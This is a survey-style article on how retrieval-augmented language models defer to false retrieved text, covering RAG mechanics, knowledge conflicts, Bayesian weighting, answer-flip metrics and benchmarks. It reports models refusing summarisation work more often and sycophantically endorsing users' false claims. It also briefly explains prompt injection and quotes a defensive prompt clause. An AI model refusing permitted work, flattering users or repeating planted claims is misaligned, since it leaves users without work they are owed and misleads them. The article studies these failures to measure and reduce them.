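# Deference to injected context in retrieval-augmented language models: causes, effect of scale, and mitigations

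## Retrieved text and stored knowledge

A large language model is a program that learns many facts while learning to predict the next word of a text. Systems that use these models often supply extra text with the question, such as a web page, the output of a calculator, or a note from an earlier conversation. The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, and *injected context* is any text that a system places in the prompt as information, whether that text is accurate, mistaken or deliberately planted.

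Injected context is meant to change a model's answers. For example, a news page can supply the result of a match played after the model's training ended. But a page that contains an error can also lead a model to repeat that error when it would have answered correctly without the page. *Deference to context* means relying on a claim from the context more than its source and evidence warrant.

### How a retrieval system answers

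A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers each question using documents that it fetches for that question and places in the model's prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and used a trained encoder to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Answering a question then took four steps.

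1. The question comes in as the query, and another encoder turns it into a vector of the same kind.
2. The retriever compares the question's vector with those of the passages, by taking their inner product, and returns the few passages with the highest scores (five or ten during training).
3. The system joins each passage to the question, so that the model receives both as one input.
4. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, writes the answer token by token. A token is a word or part of a word, and each new one depends on the question, the passage and the tokens already written.

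Where there were several passages, Lewis and colleagues weighted each by its retrieval score. For a question x, an answer y and retrieved passages z, one version of their model computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight of a passage and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer given that passage. Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and gives some wrong answer a probability of 0.9, while another has a weight of 0.3 and gives the same answer a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of the wrong answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The weight reflects how well a passage fits the question, not whether the passage is true, and a page with one wrong name in it may fit about as well as the correct page. Simpler retrievers have the same limit. BM25, one of two retrievers that *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested, needs no training and scores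 passages by the terms they share with the question.

Current systems usually skip the weighted sum and put all the passages into a single prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the model the question, a numbered list of passages, and a request for a short answer. It also tells the model that the numbers give the order of the passages and have no bearing on credibility, so any sorting of good passages from bad is left to the model.

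Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system correctly answered 44.5% of Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, while the best model without documents in their comparison, which had 11 billion parameters, answered 36.6%. They could also update the system's knowledge by replacing the document collection, without retraining. Retrieval requires extra storage and computation, which *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) tries to reduce by training retrieved information into an added memory.

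### Stored knowledge, and how firmly a model holds it

*Stored knowledge* is the information a model can supply from its trained weights alone. Research papers usually call it "parametric knowledge". In an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest". A model's *closed-book answer* is the answer it gives to a question when no context is supplied.

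A RAG system draws on stored knowledge as well as retrieved text. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' system still produced the correct answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context supports a different answer from the model's closed-book answer, which is the one it gives without retrieved text.

Context should sometimes override a model's stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained while Argentina held the men's football World Cup, before Spain won the title in the 2026 final. If the prompt includes a sentence about that final, the model should rely on it over what it has stored.

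Sometimes a model should favor its stored knowledge over the retrieved text. Zhou and colleagues report a question to which Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave the correct closed-book answer, "Tomb Raider". They then supplied a passage in which they had edited one assertion to support "Uncharted", a rival adventure series. Whether the model kept its answer or switched depended on the wording of its instructions. They picked the case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such switches are.

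How easily a model should change its answer depends partly on its *confidence*, which here means how strongly it favors that answer. There are three common ways to measure confidence, and the Tomb Raider question can illustrate all three (the figures are invented).

Token probability is one measure of how firmly a model holds an answer. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate. Probabilities of 0.80 for "Tomb Raider" and 0.05 for "Uncharted" show a strong preference for the first, while 0.40 and 0.35 show only a slight one. Fouilhé and colleagues check their results this way, comparing the probability of the memorised capital with that of the capital in the prompt.

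Another measure is agreement between samples. If a model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and outputs "Tomb Raider" nine times and "Uncharted" once, the agreement is 90%. This measure doesn't require access to the token probabilities, but the model has to generate ten answers instead of one.

The last measure is stated confidence, the number a model gives, such as "85%", when asked how sure it is. Getting this number takes little compute, but it is also generated text and may not match the other two measures. A model could state 95% and still give "Uncharted" in four samples out of ten.

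It matters whether a model's confidence is measured before or after it reads a retrieved passage. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined 1,000 cases in which Llama2-7B had dropped its own answer for that of a contradicting passage. In 91.3% of them, the model gave the new answer a probability of at least 95%, measured against its old answer and "uncertain". High confidence after reading therefore doesn't show that the passage was right. Closed-book answers can also change without a contradicting passage. Xie and colleagues had eight models write out the background to their own answers, then showed each model its own text and asked again. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, depending on the model.

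### How false text reaches a prompt

Much false text was once true. The Wikipedia copy that Lewis and colleagues used dates from December 2018, when France were football world champions, so a system that still searched it today would miss the results of the two World Cups since. Other pages were wrong from the start because their writers made mistakes. Satirical articles and forum pranks often depend on their setting to work as jokes, and a retriever that extracts 100 words omits that setting.

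A passage can also be accurate and still mislead, if the retriever fetches it for the wrong question. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, simulated this by giving models passages on related topics that did not contain the answer. They also found that a model did worse with misleading tool results than with none. It solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems with a working calculator, 52% with no calculator results, and 14% with a calculator that returned misleading results.

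Finally, some people plant false passages deliberately, in the hope that a system will repeat them.

All of these are false *claims*, which differ from hidden *instructions*. If a retrieved page contains the sentence "The answer is Uncharted", the model has a claim to assess. If it contains "Reply only in French", the model has an order from someone without the authority to give one, a problem usually known as prompt injection. The prompt in Zhou and colleagues includes a clause telling the model to treat passages as evidence and not as instructions. That clause addresses orders but does nothing about the edited assertion, because it is the kind of evidence the model is supposed to use. A model could ignore every order in a document and lose very little, but retrieving the document would be pointless if the model ignored every claim in it.

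The user's message can also contain a false claim. *Sycophancy* is a model's excessive tendency to go along with what a user seems to want or believe. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define *factual sycophancy* as the case in which a model endorses a claim because the user appears to support it, though the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false.

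### Two early experiments with opposite results

Early researchers of knowledge conflicts worried about the reverse failure, in which a question-answering model ignores its passage and recites an answer from training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by replacing the correct answer throughout each passage with another name. In a passage on the First World War, for example, they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in that war.

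They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and sorted its new answers into the original name, the substitute, and anything else. Their main measure was the memorisation ratio,

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

which is 0 for a model that always follows the passage and 1 for a model that never does. The main models were versions of T5, a Google language model, which Longpre and colleagues had trained further on question answering. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the substitute name rarely more than half the time. It went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. (The rest were other answers, most of them wrong.) The habit was strongest on questions the model had seen in training, or ones very like them.

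Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault to correct. They added altered passages to the training data and marked the substituted answers as correct. The memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unfamiliar questions with unaltered passages rose by 4 to 7 points. But because the altered passages were false, this also trained the model to repeat false information from a passage.

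Two years later Xie and colleagues got close to the opposite result. They suspected that swapping names left passages too clumsy to be a fair test. In one of their examples, ChatGPT read a passage that called London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, and still answered "Washington D.C." So they instead collected each model's closed-book answer, chose a rival answer, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage from scratch supporting the rival. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The tested models then chose between their own answer, the rival and "uncertain".

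When models saw two such passages and none supporting their own answer, they hardly ever kept that answer. On PopQA the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 2.6% for Llama2-7B. Google's PaLM2 had the highest ratio of the eight models, at 15.8%. Switching answers was not always harmful, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had got wrong closed-book, and for those the rival answer could be the true one.

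Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to coherence. This explanation has good support because they tried both kinds of passage on the same models, which often kept their answers when names were swapped but mostly gave them up when the passages were fluent. The incoherence of a swapped passage more likely comes from the surrounding facts, such as the monument still being in Washington, than from grammar, since human graders in Longpre and colleagues' study found 84% of the same-type swaps grammatical.

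Coherence can't be the full explanation. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also used swapped names, but tested a model trained to read several passages at once, and found memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions. Longpre and colleagues trained their main models on one retrieved passage per question and found that the models answered from memory more often when those training passages were less relevant. This makes sense because a model does better in training by answering from memory if the passage often lacks the answer.

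Models also keep their own answer more often when something in the prompt supports it. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for each side, GPT-4's memorisation ratio rose to 65.4%, and it was still 50.3% when two passages opposed the model's answer and one supported it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a smaller effect in newer models. Shown a single sentence with a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the rates were 85.1% and 84.0%.

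A single bare sentence is hardly persuasive, so for these models coherence may be little more than the absence of obvious signs that a text is unreliable. Longer text can still have a stronger effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models they tried, by a median of 0.19. But in one of them, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question had a similar effect, raising the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often shifted answers back towards the models' stored knowledge.

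## When following the context is a mistake

A model that changes its answer after reading a passage may have done the right thing, even if the new answer is wrong. Similarly, a doctor who relies on a normally accurate blood test will occasionally treat the wrong illness, but that doesn't make the doctor gullible. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is correct. Judging by correctness would penalize the model for lacking information it had no way to get.

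A model therefore defers to context when it changes its answer more than the source and the evidence justify, whether or not the new answer is true. If it drops a well-founded answer because of an anonymous forum comment, it has deferred even if the comment happens to be right. Adopting an error from a normally reliable encyclopedia is reasonable when the model has little other information on the subject, so it doesn't count as deference.

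Applying this definition is harder than checking answers against a key, because a researcher has to know how reliable the source is. Most experiments count wrong answers instead. This is a fair substitute when the false text gives the model little reason to believe it, but it works poorly when the text looks just like text from a trustworthy source.

### Hallucination, hidden instructions and faithful reporting

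*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) distinguishes factual hallucination, which departs from established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the text in the prompt. Deference can produce a factual error that agrees with the prompt. A checker that compares the answer only with the retrieved documents would miss the error, and telling the model to stick more closely to its documents would make the problem worse.

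Deference also differs from obeying a hidden instruction, which is an order rather than a claim, and from faithfully reporting what a source says. A model that has read only a leaflet could write "The leaflet gives the dose as 50 mg", which can be accurate even if the leaflet is wrong. If it writes "The dose is 50 mg" instead, it adopts the claim, and whether it should do so depends on how far the leaflet deserves trust.

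### How far a source should move an answer

Bayes' rule gives an exact standard for how much weight a claim deserves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) applies it to a model that has a probability for each possible answer before a source proposes one of them. The model should multiply its initial probability for each answer by the chance that the source would have made this proposal if that answer were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

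Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.05, and C and D 0.025 each. A source gives B as the answer. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the three wrong options.

Suppose r is 0.80. If B is true, the chance that the source proposes B is 0.80. If A is true, the source has made one particular mistake out of three, which has a chance of 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.067 = 0.060 for A and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 for B, with about 0.002 each for C and D, so A is still the most probable answer. If r is 0.95, the same steps make B the most probable.

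| Option | Before the source | Source right 80% of the time | Source right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 58% | 24% |
| B | 5% | 39% | 75% |
| C | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| D | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

If the weaker source proposes B, the model's confidence in A should fall from 90% to 58%. Switching to B would then be a mistake, and so would staying 90% confident in A. Switching is correct reasoning if the stronger source proposes B. In both cases, this holds whichever option is true.

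The tipping point is easy to find. With n options and evenly spread errors, the source multiplies the odds of B against any other option by

(n − 1) · r / (1 − r)

which is 12 for the weaker source and 57 for the stronger one. A started out 18 times as likely as B, so B overtakes it once r passes 6/7, or about 86%. A less confident model should switch sooner. If it had started with 60% for A, 20% for B and 10% for each of the others, any source that was right more than half the time would be enough.

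The example depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are evenly spread. If B is a popular misconception, and the source proposes B every time it gets an A question wrong, the multiplier for B against A falls from 57 to 19 and even the 95% source leaves the two nearly level. The other is that the model's 90% is realistic. A model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it claims 90% should give way sooner than the sum suggests. (In practice, every model that Kawada and Kellis measured gave its initial preferences less weight than Bayes' rule does.)

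A working system also needs an estimate of r. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, start from the share of contexts that are right in a given deployment, which they call π. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, so a system should answer only when its best option has a probability above one half. Any policy that ignores π then has an average score of

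S(π) = π · S(right contexts) + (1 − π) · S(wrong contexts)

A method's average score changes linearly with π, the share of contexts that are right, and a system that knew π could always match or beat that score. Pham Van and Tran tested the idea on questions whose supporting facts they could leave intact or replace with wrong ones. With a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters, methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 per 100 questions on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. A method with scores of 70 and −60 would average 57 if 90% of contexts were right, but only 5 if half were. Trusting every document may therefore work for a company's checked manuals but fail on the open web.

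### Hard cases

Some cases look like deference until one asks what the question is about.

If the 2026 World Cup final was played after a model's training data ends, the model should accept even a mediocre news site's report of who won. However sure the model is about earlier champions, the title is contested on a known schedule, so its old answer may be out of date. A made-up result on a similar site would look much the same to the model. If it had no way to tell the two reports apart, believing the false one would be bad luck rather than deference.

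A private company rule is a simpler case. Suppose an employee asks how much notice she must give before taking leave, and her company's handbook requires 21 days. The model may have seen 14 days in many other handbooks, but those don't apply to her employer. Her company's handbook nearly settles the question, unless it is an old edition.

A model can reason from a fictional premise without treating it as true. If a user invents a world where wood is magnetic and asks what happens to a ship's compass there, the model should reason from that premise. Applying it to a later question about real wood would be a mistake.

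Summaries are harder because the user wants to know what a document contains and may also act on it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, using documents built around wrong answers to exam questions in health, psychology and economics. They used only questions that all five of their models could reliably answer without help, and put each document into a realistic request, such as drafting an official leaflet. They checked whether the model flagged the false claim, corrected it, made clear which statements came from the document, and left readers able to verify them. By these criteria, a good summary can include the error if it attributes the error to the document and warns the reader.

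As the documents became more plausible, the share of the models' responses that flagged the conflict dropped from nearly all to about a quarter. The models themselves rated plausibility, so expert ratings might have produced a different trend. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

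In the best-known case from a deployed product, Google's AI Overviews repeated a joke as advice. In May 2024 the feature, which places an AI-written summary above the search results, told some users to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported this advice and a recommendation to eat one rock a day, and noted that some answers seemed to come from Reddit comments or the satirical site The Onion. Fortune (2024) reported that the pizza answer suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce.

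Google's explanation that month, *AI Overviews*, attributed the glue advice to sarcastic forum posts. Almost nobody had written seriously about eating rocks, so the system found a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google added that the overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because it had built them to show only information that top search results support. That fits the distinction above, since the glue advice was false but matched a retrieved page.

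A joke on a forum is very weak support for eating glue, so the model's advice fits the definition of deference. Nobody measured what the model would have answered without the pages, so Pham Van and Tran's claim that it "knew better" is untested. It might have rejected glue if asked directly, or the product's design might have prevented it from contradicting the search results. Google mostly responded by changing what reached the model. It limited satire and user-written content, and stopped showing overviews for some nonsensical queries.

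### FaithEval and the case for following the passage

Many researchers treat agreement with the supplied text as the goal. FaithEval is a prominent example. For one of its three tests, Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, picked a wrong option for each, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and shipbuilders who used magnetised timber, and a model scores a point for answering that wood is magnetic.

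In a test by Ming and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. The researchers consider this a serious failure because people given a sample of the same task found the passage's answer 95% of the time.

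There is a good case for this standard when someone asks what a contract or a medical record contains, because they need the answer that is in the document. If the model substitutes something from its training without saying so, the user can't trace the answer and may miss an error they needed to find. FaithEval's scoring is reasonable when the prompt explicitly tells the model to use only the passage. Without that instruction, the question about the branch is about real wood, and the same scoring would reward deference to the passage.

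FaithEval gives a model credit for spotting a contradiction between documents. In another of its tests, two passages support different answers and the prompt tells the model to reply "conflict". In the science test, by contrast, the passage contradicts common knowledge, and the model gets no credit for pointing this out.

Luo and colleagues later gave FaithEval questions to five models from 2026 and counted the true option as correct. They used only questions that the models could answer unaided, and asked for a short justification and the letter of the chosen option. FaithEval was the only set in their comparison on which the models did not adopt the passage's answer in most cases. The models usually adopted false answers from subtler documents on professional subjects. A model that rejects a claim that wood is magnetic may therefore still accept a false claim about psychology, so a low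 FaithEval score is weak evidence that a model resists false text in general.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes a rival standard called situated faithfulness, the ability to answer correctly whether the context is right or wrong. The score is the average of a model's accuracy with correct contexts and its accuracy with incorrect ones. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without context has a ceiling of 80%, because it could in principle reach 100% with correct contexts but can't be expected to exceed 60% with incorrect ones.

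This standard is based on outcomes, so it can penalise a model for trusting a source that deserved trust. The equal weighting also amounts to assuming that half of all contexts are wrong, which may greatly overstate the error rate of a source such as a company handbook.

### When the task decides which source should win

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict fixed and varied the task. They started from questions with two or more acceptable answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others, and treated that answer as the model's stored belief. Then they gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For a question about grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage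 might attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one might attribute them to a dance party.

Each passage appeared in several tasks. In one, the model had to copy out the relevant sentence, which needs hardly any knowledge. In another, it had to answer only from the passage, and in a third, it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. In two more, it had to give both sides of the disagreement, in one by combining the passage with stored knowledge and in the other by comparing two retrieved passages.

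Conflict between the passage and the model's beliefs did little harm to copying but lowered accuracy on the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 was asked to answer from its own belief, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it was asked to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. The model sometimes relied on the source it had been told to ignore, whether that was the passage or its own beliefs.

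Sun and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right. The percentages of exactly correct answers for two smaller models show the trade-off.

| Model and instruction | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own belief only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |
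| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B, own belief only | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |

For both models, the explanation helped when the model was supposed to follow the passage and hurt when it wasn't. Firmer instructions helped only a little. Telling Mistral-7B that it "MUST" use only its own knowledge raised its score on plausible contradictions from about 15% to 23%. The models did worst when they had to give both answers. When asked to combine a plausible contradicting passage with their own knowledge, the five smaller models gave exactly the two expected answers at most 2.1% of the time.

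In the own-belief task, the "correct" answer is whatever the model believed beforehand, and the contradicting answer may be just as well supported, so these scores don't measure truth. GPT-5.2's drop from 89.2% to 33.7% shows that it failed to follow the instruction, but not whether its new answers were worse.

Jeripity Venkata found that newer models also adjust how much they follow a document to suit the task, though some adjust more than others. Five models followed a false sentence in a document nearly every time when told to answer only from that document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

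### Passing one test and failing the other

The two standards can give the same model very different scores. A model that always repeated the passage would get full marks on FaithEval's science test but only 50% for situated faithfulness, because it would be right with every correct context and wrong with every incorrect one. A model that ignored every passage and knew 96% of the answers would score 96% for situated faithfulness and at most 4% on the science test. If the questions were obscure and it knew only 20% of the answers, its situated faithfulness would fall to 20%, well below the 50% of the model that always repeated the passage.

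A model could do well on both by following its instructions, using only the passage when told to and weighing the evidence when asked for the truth. But many real prompts contain only documents and a question, with no indication of which the user wants. In those cases, what the model does will depend partly on whether its training rewarded agreeing with any passage or rejecting false ones.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a test that could distinguish good judgement from a general habit of agreeing or refusing. The test would pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, insufficient evidence, and an instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. Researchers would label in advance which source the model should follow in each version. They could also vary a passage's date and origin without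 changing the candidate answers, and count both the changes a model should have made and those it shouldn't have.

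## Measuring deference by answer flips

The most direct test for deference is to ask a model the same question with and without a false passage and see whether its answer changes. A *harmful flip* is a change from a correct closed-book answer to a wrong one after context is added, and a *beneficial flip* is a change from a wrong closed-book answer to the correct one.

### Building the test

Zhou and colleagues followed a procedure that is typical of this work.

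1. They fixed the questions, the correct answers and one wrong answer per question before running any model. The wrong answer was of the same type as the correct one, such as another city.
2. They asked each model every question with no passage and recorded its closed-book answer.
3. They set apart the questions that the model had answered correctly, since a model can't lose an answer it never had.
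4. They took an accurate passage for each question and edited the one assertion that contained the answer, so that the passage supported the chosen wrong answer.
5. They asked the question again with the edited passage and counted how often the model gave the chosen wrong answer.

They divided this count by the number of questions set apart in step 3 and called the result the misleading rate. If a model gives a third answer or no answer, the question stays in the denominator but isn't added to the count.

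Six people checked a sample of 1,000 edited passages and judged that 88.1% supported the wrong answer, still addressed the question, read fluently and didn't give away the correct answer. In a separate run on 500 trivia questions, Zhou and colleagues also gave two models with 8 billion parameters the unedited passages. With these, the models produced the chosen wrong answer at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% with the edited passages, so the edits caused almost all of these errors.

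The two flip rates have different denominators:

harmful flip rate = harmful flips / questions answered correctly closed-book

beneficial flip rate = beneficial flips / questions answered wrongly closed-book

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, apply the same two ratios to models that read other models' answers. A harmful flip can be a change to any wrong answer, so the harmful flip rate is always at least as high as the misleading rate.

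An early version of this split shows why the denominators matter. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged models on their answers with lines such as the one in the title. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its correct ones, which looks like good judgement. But its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, because it had started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. (Laban and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, so the 30.3% isn't a beneficial flip rate.)

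Harmful and beneficial flips should be tested with different texts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) pairs correct first answers with objections that contain no new information, and wrong first answers with relevant evidence. The equivalent test with documents gives the model false passages for questions it answers correctly without them, and true passages for questions it gets wrong.

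### A worked count

Suppose Model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book. When given false passages, it gets 240 of those 800 wrong, so its harmful flip rate is 30%. When given true passages, it correctly answers 150 of the 200 questions it had missed, so its beneficial flip rate is 75%. For simplicity, assume that true passages never make a correct answer wrong and false passages never make a wrong answer correct.

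Model B also knows 800 answers, but documents influence it less.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 800 | 800 |
| Lost to false passages | 240 (30%) | 160 (20%) |
| Repaired by true passages | 150 (75%) | 70 (35%) |
| Accuracy if every passage is true | 95% | 87% |
| Accuracy if every passage is false | 56% | 64% |
| Accuracy if half are true, at random | 75.5% | 75.5% |

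On a test where half the passages are true, the two models have the same accuracy, though Model A gains more from true passages and loses more from false ones. Model A is more accurate when more than half of the passages are true. Subtracting one rate from the other is also misleading. For Model A, 75% minus 30% suggests a large net gain, but it loses 90 more correct answers to false passages than it gains from true ones.

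Zhou and colleagues found a real case of this kind. With accurate passages, Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, answered 88.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and Llama-3-8B answered 78.2%. With passages edited to support a chosen wrong answer, Search-R1 gave that answer to 40.0% of the questions it could already answer correctly, compared with 23.2% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are for passages with the answer near the start and a prompt that let the models use their own knowledge instead of the passages. Testing only with accurate passages would favor Search-R1 and miss its greater deference to false ones.

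### Ranking models that know different things

Harmful flip rates are hard to compare between models because each model's rate is measured on a different set of questions, the ones it already knows. Suppose Model C knows only the 400 easiest questions and switches to a wrong answer on 80 of them, a rate of 20%. Model A switches on 60 of those same 400, or 15%, but it also knows 400 harder questions and switches on 180 of those, or 45%. Model A's overall rate is 30%, which is higher than Model C's, even though Model A resists false passages better on the 400 questions both models know.

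In Zhou and colleagues' run of 500 questions, Llama-3-8B answered 338 correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 259 correctly, but only 232 questions were answered correctly by both. Comparing the models on these shared questions is fairer, but it leaves out every question that only one model answered correctly, and that model may be easiest to mislead on those questions.

Some "known" answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses on 200 questions with four options each, it will get about 50 right, and those 50 will count as known. If it guessed again on those 50, it would get about three-quarters of them wrong, even without a passage. Asking each question several times at the start removes most of these cases.

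### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

A flip rate records only whether an answer changed. A passage can also weaken a model's preference without reversing it, and log-odds can detect this. They compare the probability of the model's own answer with that of the passage's answer:

log-odds = ln( p(own answer) / p(passage's answer) )

The movement is the log-odds before the passage minus the log-odds after it. Suppose a model starts with 90% for its own answer and 5% for the rival. Its own answer is 18 times as likely as the rival, so the log-odds are 2.89. After the model reads a passage, its own answer is only 4 times as likely, and the log-odds are 1.39. The movement is 1.50, but the answer has not flipped.

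On another question, the model's own answer starts only 3 times as likely as the rival. The same movement of 1.50 makes the rival 1.5 times as likely, so the answer flips. The flip rate counts only this second passage, although both passages had the same effect.

Log-odds also make it possible to compare the model's shift toward a source's answer with the shift that the source's reliability justifies. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the source that was right 80% of the time multiplied the odds of its answer by 12, a log-odds shift of ln 12, or 2.48. If the model's log-odds shift by much more than that, it is giving the source too much weight, whether or not its answer changes. But this measure needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

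### Override rates as false passages accumulate

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how harmful flips increase as more of the context becomes false. She used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around popular misconceptions. GPT-4o correctly answered 74 closed-book, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 49.

Each question then came with three passages. The accurate ones were from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones in the style of an encyclopedia. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. Yigit-Sert's "parametric override rate" is the share of known questions that a model no longer answered correctly.

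| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| One | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| Two | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| Three | 0.568 | 0.563 |

With three false passages, both models failed on more than half of the questions they had previously answered correctly. For example, one model changed its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion.

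But the models also lost about 40% of their known answers when every passage came from Wikipedia. With three false passages instead of none, this loss rose by only 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved passages contained noise or incomplete evidence, which is plausible because a passage can match a question's words without answering it.

Her confidence scores suggest that many of the wrong answers given with accurate Wikipedia passages were hedged. She rated the wording of each wrong answer as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with accurate ones, so those given with accurate passages averaged at most 0.4. An override rate that includes hedged answers overstates how often a model adopted a false claim.

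The samples are also small, so the general rise is better supported than any single step in it. With 74 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 0.568 is about 11 points either way. Llama's apparent peak at two false passages is a difference of one question (0.583 versus 0.563).

Other work has found that accurate context can disturb answers too. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered the accuracy of every model tested, though by less, and so did showing a model its own earlier answer.

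### How many documents it takes

Retrieval systems usually return several documents, some of which may repeat one another. Naphade (2026) studied this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The dataset's 15,058 documents came from Google searches for each side of every question.

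Naphade first gave each model all the documents for a question, which on average were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Then, for 200 questions, he gave models up to ten documents that all contradicted their closed-book answer, either distinct documents or rewordings of a single one. He averaged the number of documents it took to change the answer, including only the cases where it did change.

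| Model | Flips, both sides shown | Flips, distinct opposing documents | Documents needed | Flips, paraphrases of one document | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

When an answer changed, one or two opposing documents were usually enough to change it. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases in sets of one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the sets grew.

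The paraphrase result is evidence of deference, even though the questions have no agreed answers and the flips are therefore not harmful. Rewording a document adds no new evidence, so a model that shifts further after the fifth version than after the first is counting repetition as evidence.

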